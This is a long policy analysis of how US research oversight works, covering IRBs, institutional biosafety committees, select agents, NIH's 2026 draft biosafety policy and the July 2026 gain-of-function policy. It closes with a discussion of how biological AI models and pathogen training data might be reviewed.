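In a separate test, the investigators created their own fake IRB, also with only a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services put the fake board on its public register. The department also approved an assurance, a written promise to follow the rules on human participants, from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer.

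Three employees at the department handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month. Officials told GAO that they didn't check whether the information was true and that more checking would not be worthwhile even if they had the resources. They expected anyone lying to be caught when applying for a grant. But representatives of one of the boards that rejected the device said that the fake company's assurance number had made the company look credible. The department later added notices to its website saying that registration and assurances are not evidence of a board's competence. People could misread NIH's proposed biosafety assurance in the same way if NIH approved it on paperwork alone.

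ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast responded that it now saw "vulnerabilities" in a system it had thought well protected. The FDA sent the board a warning letter in April 2009. Coast agreed to take no new studies of FDA-regulated products and to enroll no new participants in existing ones, and it later closed.

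Coast's closure supports Eisenman's point that exposure can ruin a reviewer. But Coast had reviewed drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies and advertised a "triple check" for quality, and researchers had named it in more than 70 federal assurances. Its customers had not driven it out of business, and it took a government test to expose the problem.

### What one covert test can prove

In the test, a working board with large clients approved a protocol from a company that did not exist, although two other boards considered the protocol unsafe. One case is enough to show that this can happen. The finding about the department is stronger, because officials confirmed that they never checked whether applicants were telling the truth.

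The test can't show how common bad boards are. Even if GAO had chosen the three boards at random, one approval would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true rate. GAO also chose boards with lighter paperwork, which were probably more lenient than average. On the day of the hearing, Adil Shamoo, a biochemist at the University of Maryland, told The Scientist (*Trial safety lacking, says GAO*) that "if there is 10% bad IRBs", a million people could be at risk. The 10% was a supposition, which the test neither supports nor rules out.

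GAO's way of choosing boards makes more sense as a model of a dishonest applicant's behavior. Someone looking for easy approval would also avoid boards with demanding forms, and might try several others. The worst boards therefore matter more than the average one for this kind of abuse. If one board in ten would pass a bad protocol, an applicant who tried ten boards at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that would pass it.

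The results also reflect two different skills. Two of the three boards recognised that the study was dangerous, but none questioned the forged CV or licence. A board can be good at judging science and poor at detecting lies, and most bad protocols probably involve no deception.

GAO sent nothing to university boards, so it couldn't compare paid reviewers with in-house ones. Its result also doesn't apply directly to biosafety, because a commercial IBC normally deals with a real clinic and at least one of its employees, which would make a wholly invented site harder to pass off. But a committee that, like Coast, didn't verify a false statement about a product could still approve the wrong precautions.

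### How often inspectors visit private boards

Private IRBs have become far more important since the test. GAO found that boards independent of the institutions that conduct or sponsor research reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although they made up only about 2% of registered boards. WCG and Advarra accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021. Federal policy contributed to this growth. Since 2020, most federally funded multisite studies have had to use a single board, a role in which private boards had the most experience. The government had also made clear that an institution would not be liable for an outside board's violations, which made institutions more willing to hand over reviews.

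Two federal bodies, the FDA and the health department's Office for Human Research Protections, inspect IRBs. GAO compared their work over fiscal years 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | Office for Human Research Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Coverage in an average year | About 13% of the organisations that run boards | Less than 1% of boards |
| What inspectors examine | Up to 3 protocols and up to a year of minutes | 30 to 50 studies, at least six months of minutes, and one or two live meetings |
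| Findings | Violations serious enough for official action in 4% of inspections | Violations by the board in 42% of inspections |

The two violation rates are not directly comparable, because the FDA's includes only the most serious category and two-thirds of the other office's inspections followed an allegation. Even so, 52% of that office's routine inspections found violations by the board. A team that reads dozens of studies and watches a meeting will probably find problems that an inspector who reviews three protocols misses.

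The FDA took official action after 7% of its inspections of independent boards, somewhat more than average, and after 10% of its inspections of boards inside private companies. This is weak evidence that a company's own board is more likely to break the rules than one it hires, because the FDA doesn't choose boards to inspect at random and considers their past findings. The violations it cited most often were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which may have little to do with the quality of the boards' decisions.

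The Office for Human Research Protections made its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. It had made none earlier because its authority to do so was unclear until new rules in 2018.

Most large private boards are also accredited by a private organisation, the only one that accredits such programmes in the United States. Its assessors review policies and interview staff, but some experts and federal officials told GAO that the assessors don't audit a board's meetings or decisions. Federal officials also knew of no evidence that accreditation improves a board's work. Neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people. GAO recommended that the agencies work out how to measure this, and the department agreed.

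### Sharing a committee without hiring a company

Institutions can also rely on one another's committees. Under the Boston and Cambridge agreement that Caruso and colleagues helped draft, each IBC decides, project by project, whether to accept another committee's review or do its own.

Under the agreement, the reviewing committee assesses the application, keeps the minutes and handles any suspension. The institution that relies on it still trains its own staff, inspects its own laboratories and provides occupational health care. Both must make sure that incidents are reported to NIH. Inspection therefore stays with people who are nearby. By contrast, in GAO's small sample of IRBs, none of the four university or hospital boards that also reviewed studies for outside institutions made routine visits to those studies.

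Relying on another institution's committee can give a project better reviewers. If a researcher wants to use a neighbouring institution's BSL-3 laboratory, the committee there already knows the building and the hazards, so her own institution can accept its review. An institution with no committee of its own can also rely on another's. The reviewing committee isn't competing for customers, so it has less reason to be lenient. It may still be lenient, because many of the people involved know each other and some members hold posts at both institutions.

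Caruso and colleagues reported less duplicate review and more trust between staff at different institutions, though they gave no figures. They had seen no problems with incidents or compliance but expected some eventually. Fewer studies used the agreement than they had hoped. Researchers had few occasions to use it because most academic projects change through amendments to existing approvals, and trials often add new sites months after the first review.

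NIH's rule on local members limits the Boston agreement to one metropolitan area. But a company can meet the same requirement in any city by paying local people to join a committee whose experts also sit on hundreds of others.

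## Comparison with oversight backed by law, inspection or federal approval

NIH can enforce its Guidelines only through its grants. Other American authorities oversee research under statutes or city ordinances, send inspectors, or require federal approval before research begins. The closest comparisons are the Federal Select Agent Program, the rules of Boston and Cambridge, and the assurances that institutions must give before doing research on people or animals. All of them can apply in buildings where biosafety committees also oversee research.

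| | NIH Guidelines | Select Agent Program | Boston and Cambridge | Human and animal research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Condition of NIH funding | Federal statute and regulations | City ordinances and health regulations | Federal regulations for research on people; statutes and a funding policy for animals |
| Who reviews | The local IBC, with NIH for a few experiments | Federal staff register the laboratory, and the FBI screens each person with access | The local IBC, plus a city committee | A local board or committee, under an assurance that a federal office has approved |
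| Inspection | BSL-4 laboratories; others "as deemed necessary" | Annual, by the institution; also federal visits | City health inspectors | Few boards for human research in any year; animal facilities much more often |
| Penalties | Conditions on grants, or loss of them | Suspension of work, fines, prosecution | Refusal or loss of permission to work | Suspension of the assurance, which stops federally funded studies |
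| Reach | Institutions with NIH money for genetic engineering | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Anyone in the city doing recombinant DNA research | Mostly federally funded work and drug trials; some animal research whoever funds it |

### Select agents

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold, use or transfer select agents. Congress gave it most of its current powers after the anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. Undark reports that the culprit was almost certainly a federal laboratory worker with access to the bacteria, and much of the programme is meant to keep such people from handling select agents.

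According to Haines and Gronvall, the laboratory's responsible official requests access for each person and sends a form and two sets of fingerprints to the FBI, which assesses the security risk. For the agents most open to misuse, the institution must also judge the person's suitability beforehand and continue monitoring that suitability, partly through reports from colleagues. An IBC assesses whether researchers have the training for an experiment, but the NIH Guidelines don't require it to judge whether they can be trusted with the material.

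Laboratories must also report every release, loss or theft of a select agent, even if the exposure was minimal or someone later found the missing vial. The programme publishes annual figures, including 193 reports of releases in 2018. Haines and Gronvall worry that this number will alarm readers more than it should, because it can include a vial dropped in a BSL-3 room where everyone wore protective equipment. NIH has published no comparable annual count for the work that biosafety committees oversee, so the two systems cannot be compared on this measure.

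The regulations make an official at the laboratory responsible for a yearly inspection of the registered rooms. Federal inspectors also visit and may arrive unannounced, whereas NIH used to give written notice of its site visits and did not routinely inspect laboratories. However, regulated laboratories complained that federal inspections were inconsistent and wanted a way to dispute the findings. An agency can at least compare its inspectors' reports and retrain the inspectors, but NIH has no similar way to compare committees.

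Legally binding rules did not prevent the Texas A&M infections from going unreported for a year, or the accidents at the CDC in 2014. The CDC case also shows that legally backed oversight isn't always independent, because the agency helps to police select agents and had mishandled them itself. These accidents don't show that the law is useless, since laboratories under the programme work with far more dangerous material than most IBCs review. A fair comparison would need accident rates for similar work under each regime, and nobody appears to have measured them.

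### Boston and Cambridge

Cambridge adopted its rules after residents objected in 1976 to a new virus and genetics laboratory at Harvard. The city made the NIH standards binding on everyone within its limits, but few other municipalities did the same. Boston's present rules came out of a long dispute over a high-security laboratory at Boston University, which received a federal grant for it in 2003.

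In both cities, anyone doing recombinant DNA research must have an IBC, whether or not NIH funds them, and an independent city committee can review proposed research and policies. The Boston City Council also has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. According to Boston University's Kate Mellouk, it had never used this power as of 2022.

The ordinances close the largest gap in the federal arrangement, since a company cannot avoid them by declining NIH money or leaving NIH's register. They also seem to have made companies more open. The only two large biotechnology firms that sent minutes to Hammond were in Cambridge, although two firms are too few to prove that the ordinances were the cause.

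Evidence that the ordinances prevent accidents is harder to find. Mellouk and Boston's health commission disagreed about whether they do, but neither offered accident figures. Mellouk said the extra review could slow research and frustrate scientists. Yet the two cities have remained one of the world's main centres of biotechnology for decades under these rules. This is evidence against the fear that binding rules drive research away, though Harvard, MIT and the local hospitals would keep many firms there under almost any rules.

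### Assurances for research on people and animals

The Office for Human Research Protections must approve an institution's assurance before the institution can start federally funded research on people. This lets the office penalize an institution by suspending its assurance. In July 2001 it suspended the assurance of Johns Hopkins University after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, which stopped almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The sanction was quick, and it was easier to reverse than cancelling grants would have been.

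However, the office learns little about an institution by approving its assurance, as GAO showed with a fake device company. It learns more from inspections but carries out very few.

Animal research has stricter checks. Institutions that receive funds from NIH or related agencies need an assurance from an NIH office, and their animal committees must inspect their animal facilities every six months. The Animal Welfare Act separately requires the Department of Agriculture to inspect research facilities at least once a year, whoever funds them. The act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up most laboratory animals.

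A neuroscientist who injects mice with a viral vector needs approval from both the animal care committee and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The animal care committee must inspect, twice a year, the rooms where the mice live. The IBC has no such duty, and a university without high-risk work may have no biological safety officer to inspect on the IBC's behalf. Regular inspections let a committee see whether cages are clean and staff follow the procedures, which it cannot learn from an approved form.

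The arrangements differ most clearly in what authorities can find out and how fast they can act. The Select Agent Program receives reports of releases and can halt a laboratory's work, and Boston can refuse permission to a company that has no federal grants. An approved assurance on its own shows only that somebody signed it and a federal office accepted it. All of these regimes probably make laboratories safer, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much.

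### Who should judge the institution's work

Richard Ebright told Undark that the system hands full responsibility for assessing research to "the institution that will perform" it, and he called the resulting conflict of interest "inherent". He also objects to NIH overseeing work that it funds. The two conflicts need different remedies, because a new federal agency would remove NIH's conflict but leave the institution's in place if local committees still made the decisions.

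Adelman's confrontations with senior colleagues at Virginia Tech showed that the institution has a real conflict of interest. NIH tries to address this by requiring two unaffiliated members, but Undark found that they are often scientists or biosafety experts. Adelman doubted that any committee achieved the public participation NIH had in mind. Still, none of this shows that in-house reviewers usually approve unsafe work. A committee that approves everything unanimously may be lenient, or it may have resolved the problems with the researcher before the vote.

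Ebright gave his fullest account of NIH's conflict to a Senate subcommittee in August 2022. The hearing, published as *Revisiting Gain of Function Research* (U.S. Senate, 2023), was about experiments that could make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. He did not discuss biosafety committees in his opening statement. He said that the government had paused 18 projects in 2014 but let at least 7 resume almost immediately, and that NIH had failed to identify others that met the definition. Under the policy that replaced the pause, a federal committee had reviewed only three projects in four and a half years.

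Those numbers are consistent with a funder that is reluctant to question its own grants, but also with an agency working with an unclear definition, which is how GAO explained part of the problem. NIH's decision to stop auditing committees is better evidence for Ebright's argument, because NIH explained the decision by saying that audits aren't a funder's role.

He proposed that a single federal agency, which neither performs nor funds research, should oversee these experiments under regulations with the force of law, regardless of who funds the work or where it takes place. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) argues more broadly for an agency separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes the life sciences, and cites the oversight of aviation, finance, chemicals and nuclear power. Nuclear power is the most useful example here. One commission both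 promoted and regulated it until the mid-1970s, when Congress split the commission and moved its regulatory staff to a new body. This made the regulator independent while keeping people who understood reactors.

Independence alone does not ensure inspections, however. The Office for Human Research Protections was part of NIH until 2000, when the health department moved it out, partly because of the same concern about a funder policing its grantees. It still inspected hardly any review boards in the following decades. An independent biosafety agency with as few inspectors would probably know little more about the committees than NIH does now.

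Ebright's proposal also depends on there being few cases. He estimated that the experiments he was discussing make up less than 0.1% of biomedical research, so a national body could read every proposal. Reading every application to insert a gene into a mouse would take a great many reviewers. For routine work, his argument supports independent inspection of the committees better than it supports replacing them.

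The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists three congressional bills as examples of proposals for independent federal review of such research or a ban on federal funding for it. None of these proposals would by itself change who checks an ordinary biosafety committee.

### What local review does well

NIH and many biosafety professionals defend local review on the grounds that people on site know the laboratories. In its draft policy, NIH cites "local knowledge of facilities features and personnel capacities" as a reason for an IBC to add precautions even after NIH has approved an experiment. This argument is persuasive where the hazard depends on a particular room or team. The Boston and Cambridge review agreement keeps inspection local for the same reason.

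Local knowledge helps less with an unfamiliar organism, and not every committee has it. A company that runs committees in hundreds of clinics relies mainly on experts who may never have seen the building. Local reviewers know their colleagues, which gives them information about a laboratory but also reasons not to offend the person who runs it. An outside inspector could read the committee's file and visit the laboratory while leaving the decision to the committee. NIH once did roughly this on paper, and Boston does roughly this for its most dangerous laboratories.

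NIH's second argument is that it understands the research. That is a good reason for its scientists to set containment for a new virus, but a weaker reason for NIH to be the only outside authority, since the CDC and the Department of Agriculture also employ people who understand pathogens. Checking whether a committee met and reviewed all the registered projects, and whether laboratories followed the conditions, takes less specialised knowledge.

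Barbara Johnson makes the third argument, that institutions have too much to lose to tolerate a weak committee. But they may also lose money and reputation by reporting an accident, which could explain failures to report like Texas A&M's. The incentive to keep a strong committee is also weakest for the worst accidents, because a university bears much of the cost when a technician falls ill but very little of it when a pathogen spreads through a city or beyond.

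Biosafety professionals don't all agree with NIH. ABSA International asked for more local say in choosing community members. But in one of the most popular comments in its surveys, with nine likes, a respondent urged NIH to consider building safety inspections into its grant policies and to examine how it validates "the effectiveness of each registered IBC". In another comment, with four likes, a respondent proposed replacing NIH oversight with biosafety review during the peer review of grants. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on national surveys, interviews and workshops, describes American policy as among the most sophisticated in the world but its implementation as fragmented and dependent on each institution's resources.

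### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH released a draft that would replace the Guidelines. Like the Guidelines, it would be a condition of funding, so a company without NIH money could still ignore it. But it would cover more research at institutions that do have NIH money. If an institution received any NIH funding, not just support for genetic engineering, the draft would apply to its laboratory research with biohazards, whoever paid for that research.

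The draft defines biohazards to include toxins, prions (misfolded proteins that spread and destroy nerve tissue), unmodified organisms that cause human disease, and genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants. Reviews of natural pathogens, which are now voluntary, would therefore become compulsory. The draft would exclude the deliberate release of organisms outside the laboratory and genetically modified plants. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records disagreement among microbiologists about excluding plants. Some thought non-biomedical plant research was outside a biosafety committee's job, while others feared a gap in oversight of plant work that needs no Department of Agriculture permit.

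Research done entirely on computers would also stay outside the policy. However, the draft's definition of a novel agent includes organisms made with synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence". If the CDC and NIH's laboratory manual gives no containment level for such an agent, the committee could not approve work with it until NIH set one.

An institution would need NIH to approve its written biosafety assurance before it could do covered research, and each approval would last up to four years. The assurance would name the people responsible, state whether the institution has BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories and, as far as possible, link to the institution's procedures, roster, minutes and incident reports. In return, institutions would keep a current roster online instead of sending NIH one every year.

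NIH could restrict or withdraw approval, which would give it a sanction between a warning letter and the loss of grants. The value of the approval would depend on whether anyone opened the links. NIH has put the number of committees in the thousands. If 2,000 institutions each renewed every four years, NIH would handle about 500 assurances a year, or two each working day. At that rate, staff would have time to check that a committee has met and posted proper minutes. Those checks would catch some of the idle committees that Hammond found, but the draft doesn't commit staff to doing them.

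**Incident reports.** Institutions would have to notify NIH of the more serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, and send a full report within 30 days. These include possible laboratory-acquired infections, any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, and violations such as starting work without the committee's approval, most of which now have a 30-day limit. The deadline would run only from when the institution learned of the incident, so it would not have shortened the six weeks that passed before the Mayo Clinic's biosafety office heard of its incident in 2020.

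The draft also relaxes the duty to report incidents to NIH. A university would have to report a needle-stick at BSL-2 only if the exposure required treatment specific to the agent, beyond first aid, or might have caused an infection. Otherwise the IBC would handle it.

The public would learn more about incidents, because institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, including those that don't go to NIH. At present people have to request reports under freedom of information law. On the draft form, which NIH (2026) released for comment with the policy, institutions would give a timeline, the root cause, the corrective action, and whether the committee had approved the research. They would leave out the names of everyone involved except the principal investigator. This would protect technicians, but an investigator who expects her name to appear online may be less willing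 to encourage reports.

The draft proposes a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, a federally funded body that would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses and remove identifying details. NIH would not use the reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or an environmental release. The centre would partly meet a recommendation for no-blame reporting that Haines and Gronvall found unfulfilled. NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), a record of comments from campus safety staff, also includes requests for anonymous reporting. The aviation system that inspired the centre lets pilots report their own mistakes, but the draft invites reports from institutions. A technician whose university chose not to report an incident would have no equivalent route. The draft also does not specify an operator, budget or opening date for the centre.

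A single member or subgroup could approve lower-risk work, such as research with Risk Group 2 organisms in their natural form, genetically modified Risk Group 1 organisms, and viral vectors that carry low-risk genes and can neither replicate nor insert themselves into the genome. Our neuroscientist's experiment might qualify, and so might minor changes to it. Researchers would still need approval before starting. This is stricter than the current rule for some, including those who make transgenic rodents at BSL-1, who may now start on the day they file. Read literally, the draft would also require at least one reviewer for some *E. coli* cloning that is now exempt.

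This change addresses the complaint that committees spend their time on the wrong projects. As a safeguard, members must report each such approval to the next full meeting to be recorded in the minutes, and can pass difficult cases to the committee. Readers of the minutes could see if one member was approving almost everything, as the chair once did at North Carolina State.

NIH (2026) released a draft of the compulsory form for minutes, which has spaces for votes, conflicts of interest, risks discussed, staff training and the results of laboratory inspections since the last meeting. From the inspection results, outsiders could learn whether anyone had visited the laboratories, which posted minutes often don't show. No approval could last more than three years, which answers one of the questions ABSA's members had raised about "periodic" review.

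Committees could lower the containment for Risk Group 2 agents without asking NIH. For Risk Groups 3 and 4, NIH would decide the first request. If it approved the lower level, it would publish the decision, and committees could then apply it to later projects. This would give committees shared precedents and more freedom, which some microbiologists had asked for. It would do little to resolve the disagreement over AAV between Pittsburgh and Salt Lake City, because institutions could still set stricter levels than NIH requires.

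### Faults the draft leaves alone

Under the draft policy, NIH would issue guidance, set containment for unfamiliar agents, interpret the policy, decide on assurances, review incident reports, check that institutions responded adequately to each reported incident, and publish an annual summary. The policy doesn't require NIH to routinely inspect or audit committees, and the only inspections it requires are those that institutions carry out themselves. It also drops NIH's current duty to certify and periodically inspect BSL-4 laboratories, though federal inspectors would still visit most of these because their viruses are select agents.

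NIH would therefore learn more, but mainly from institutions that report honestly. The policy would make skipping the committee's review a reportable violation, but it would not require institutions to have a process for finding research that never reached the committee. Some institutions in the 2010 survey had no such process.

The draft also sets no minimum staff or budget. In NIH's record of the meeting with campus safety staff, participants warned that smaller institutions would struggle with a wider scope and suggested giving biosafety programmes a percentage of grant money. NIH acknowledges in the draft that institutions will need resources, but offers guidance documents. The draft would no longer require an institution to have a biological safety officer just because it grows cultures of more than 10 litres. But any institution without an officer would have to assign the officer's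 duties to somebody, which the Guidelines don't currently require.

Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control of pathogen research, met NIH on 14 January 2026. According to NIH's summary of the meeting (NIH, 2026), the group asked for universal coverage, a policy written into law, full openness about accidents and a larger NIH role in approving individual projects. The draft provides much of the openness the group wanted and gives NIH more approvals for novel agents. A funding policy can't provide legal force or universal coverage, which would need legislation or formal regulations.

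These comments all came before the draft. NIH is accepting comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 and may post them after reviewing them, so no collection of responses is public yet. In February, NIH planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026). No final version appears to have come out by early October, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still describes the draft as replacing the Guidelines "when finalized". The requirements would take effect six months after publication, so if NIH publishes in December, committees will work under the present Guidelines until June 2027.

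## Current rules and proposals for reviewing biological AI models

As of November 2026, no federal law or policy required anyone to review a biological AI model before its developers trained or released it. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing updated on 16 November, found that Congress had enacted no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, in general or in biology. State law adds few requirements for these models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers of general-purpose models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require anyone to approve a model, and most models trained on biological data use far less computing power than the law's threshold.

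The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data to make it less useful for designing them. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, other researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 110 harmful human viruses, and it became modestly able to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The developers chose their own safeguard, and no federal rule required them to show a reviewer that it would work.

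The federal rules that do exist mostly take effect when someone turns a design into physical material:

| Step | Who must review it under federal rules |
|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning a biological AI model | Nobody |
| Releasing the model for download | Nobody |
| Using the model to design a sequence | Nobody, unless the researchers propose to build the design |
| Ordering the DNA | The supplier, if the buyer has federal life sciences funding |
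| Putting the DNA into cells, organisms or viruses | The IBC, where the NIH Guidelines apply and do not exempt the work |
| Federally funded work that might make an agent more dangerous | An institutional review entity and a federal body, under a policy of July 2026 that agencies are still putting into effect |

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Among 57 of the most advanced, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The analysis found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which suggests that developers were not systematically restricting access to the riskier ones. A review confined to American grant holders would miss many of these tools, whoever carried it out.

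### What the 2024 policy asked of institutions

The May 2024 policy, which preceded the July 2026 one, at least addressed model-building. It merged the federal policies on dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computational work that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

The 2024 policy was compulsory and broad for laboratory work. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments needing review and puts substantial new burdens on researchers, review bodies and administrators. The policy's request about models was voluntary, so an understaffed biosafety office would have had good reason to do the mandatory laboratory reviews first. The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump signed an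 executive order directing officials to revise or replace it.

### The in silico clauses of the July 2026 policy

The U.S. government issued the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing the hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government can fund after federal review. The new definition can cover any agent, including a previously unknown one, whereas the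 2014 dual-use policy relied on a list of 15 agents and toxins.

The policy deals with computational work in two sentences. It also applies when in silico research leads to a proposal to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, so using software to choose the mutations doesn't exempt researchers from review. But purely computational research, including developing models or using them to design new agents, "is not prohibited" unless an entity of concern takes part. The Congressional Research Service reads the clauses the same way.

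Research can be allowed under the policy without being exempt from it. The policy requires institutions with federal life sciences funding to evaluate all their life sciences research against its definitions, and it counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. A university group training a genome model would therefore seem to have to check whether its project is dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition covers only research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as a microorganism, infectious material, a toxin or a component of one of these. Model weights are none of these, so the answer would almost always be no.

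A narrower argument would cover some models. The policy includes information hazards among the harms that research could cause, and it requires investigators to consider "informational" risks. An agency could therefore conclude that a project combining laboratory work on a virus with a model trained on the results needs review partly because of the model. That conclusion would be harder to reach for a project with no laboratory work. Agencies could settle the question in their guidance.

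The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work and where. The government won't fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. This would bar a federally funded collaboration of that kind even if its model posed no danger, while an American laboratory could build a far more capable model without review. The rule concerns foreign access to research, so it does little to identify hazardous models.

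The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must also convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology meets AI, including in silico research. The government has so far committed only to this monitoring, which is the task named in the headline of Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy doesn't set a deadline for the group, require it to publish anything or let it stop a project.

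### Institutional and federal review of laboratory work

For laboratory work, the July policy combines local and federal review. Investigators must determine whether their proposals meet the definitions and attest to this in writing. A designated institutional official must certify that the institution's applications are accurate. An investigator who thinks the work might qualify completes an initial risk-benefit analysis with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise in the life sciences. If an agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the committee then write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the research from becoming dangerous.

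This committee resembles an IBC, but an IBC must have two unaffiliated members, while the policy only encourages institutions to include local residents and IBC members. The committee's members must have no conflicts of interest with the research they review, though the policy doesn't explain whether being the investigator's colleague counts as one. The policy also doesn't require the committee to publish minutes. The committee helps write the plan it oversees, and checks at least once a year whether the investigator is following it.

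The new federal part requires funding agencies to set up a single independent third-party review body for the whole government, made up of officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. The body reviews potential dangerous gain-of-function research before an agency funds it, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides. The required expertise includes cybersecurity but not AI or computational biology, although the body may add other fields. "Third-party" means separate from the particular funder and applicant. Because the agencies that fund research set up the body, it falls short of the independent regulator that Ebright proposed.

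The federal body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of each year's negative attestations, in which investigators state that their work isn't dangerous. These audits could find work that should have been reviewed but wasn't, which NIH's old site visits could do only through interviews. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any.

The penalties are heavier than those in the NIH Guidelines. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's payment decisions, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover several times its losses from those who obtain money by false statements. An investigator who carelessly ticks "no" might therefore be penalized, not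 just asked to correct the form. The threat of penalties could also lead some institutions to classify borderline work as risky, which could hinder research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported warnings from infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated studies could weaken preparation for outbreaks.

The policy only partly covers privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report once a year any potentially dangerous work paid for from other sources. If that rule had existed in 2022, Boston University might have had to report its self-funded hybrid virus. Companies with no federal money are strongly encouraged but not required to comply, and the policy warns that not complying may affect their eligibility for federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research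 would require further legislation.

### What agencies had issued by late November

NIH's notice of 28 July 2026, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, gave agencies 90 days to set up the federal review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Those periods ended on 18 October and 17 November. Projects that NIH has already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until its requirements are in place.

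A week after the November deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. The list might have missed a notice from a smaller agency, but probably not one from NIH. The policy itself may have contributed to the delay, because another passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until 16 January 2027. Institutions that receive any federal life sciences funding have the same 180 days to set up their review entities, but elsewhere the policy requires a review entity only of institutions whose research has the potential to become dangerous. A small college with a single federal grant for plant ecology can't tell from the text whether it needs one.

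Agencies moved faster on screening DNA orders. On 5 November the White House released a national screening policy, and NIH issued its guidance eight days later. NIH-funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from "Adherent Suppliers" starting 13 July 2027, and the same rule applies to benchtop synthesizers starting 11 October 2027. Earlier screening requirements remain in force until then. The suppliers must check both the customer and the sequence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and the protocols for testing suppliers.

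This too is delegated oversight, with private companies checking their own customers under government standards. Like a commercial IBC, a supplier has a financial reason to approve requests. The planned tests are an advantage over the IBC system, because a tester can order a dangerous sequence and see whether the supplier refuses. Screening would still be technically difficult, because many systems look for similarity to known hazardous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design a sequence that keeps a known hazardous function but differs enough to escape them.

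The Congressional Research Service points out that the screening policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools. In late November, NIH was still considering its draft biosafety policy, which would exclude purely computational research.

### A federal board with local committees

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal to draw on the committees' history, argues that controlling the most dangerous new data would make the most dangerous models harder to build. It notes that Evo 2 and ESM3, a protein model, did worse on virus-related tasks when developers left viral data out of their training. It also cites the fine-tuning study as evidence that adding such data restores some of the ability.

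They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
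| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, or resistance to immunity and treatment in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How variants from families likely to cause human pandemics become worse than natural strains | Screening of users in advance |

The names resemble those of biosafety levels, but a data level doesn't correspond to the laboratory level with the same number. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside secure computing environments. They would run their code there and take out only results that had passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar the export of raw weights of models trained there on the most hazardous data. They also suggest that the operators of these environments could require safety evaluations before anyone takes a model out. The scheme would therefore include some review of models when developers need restricted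 data.

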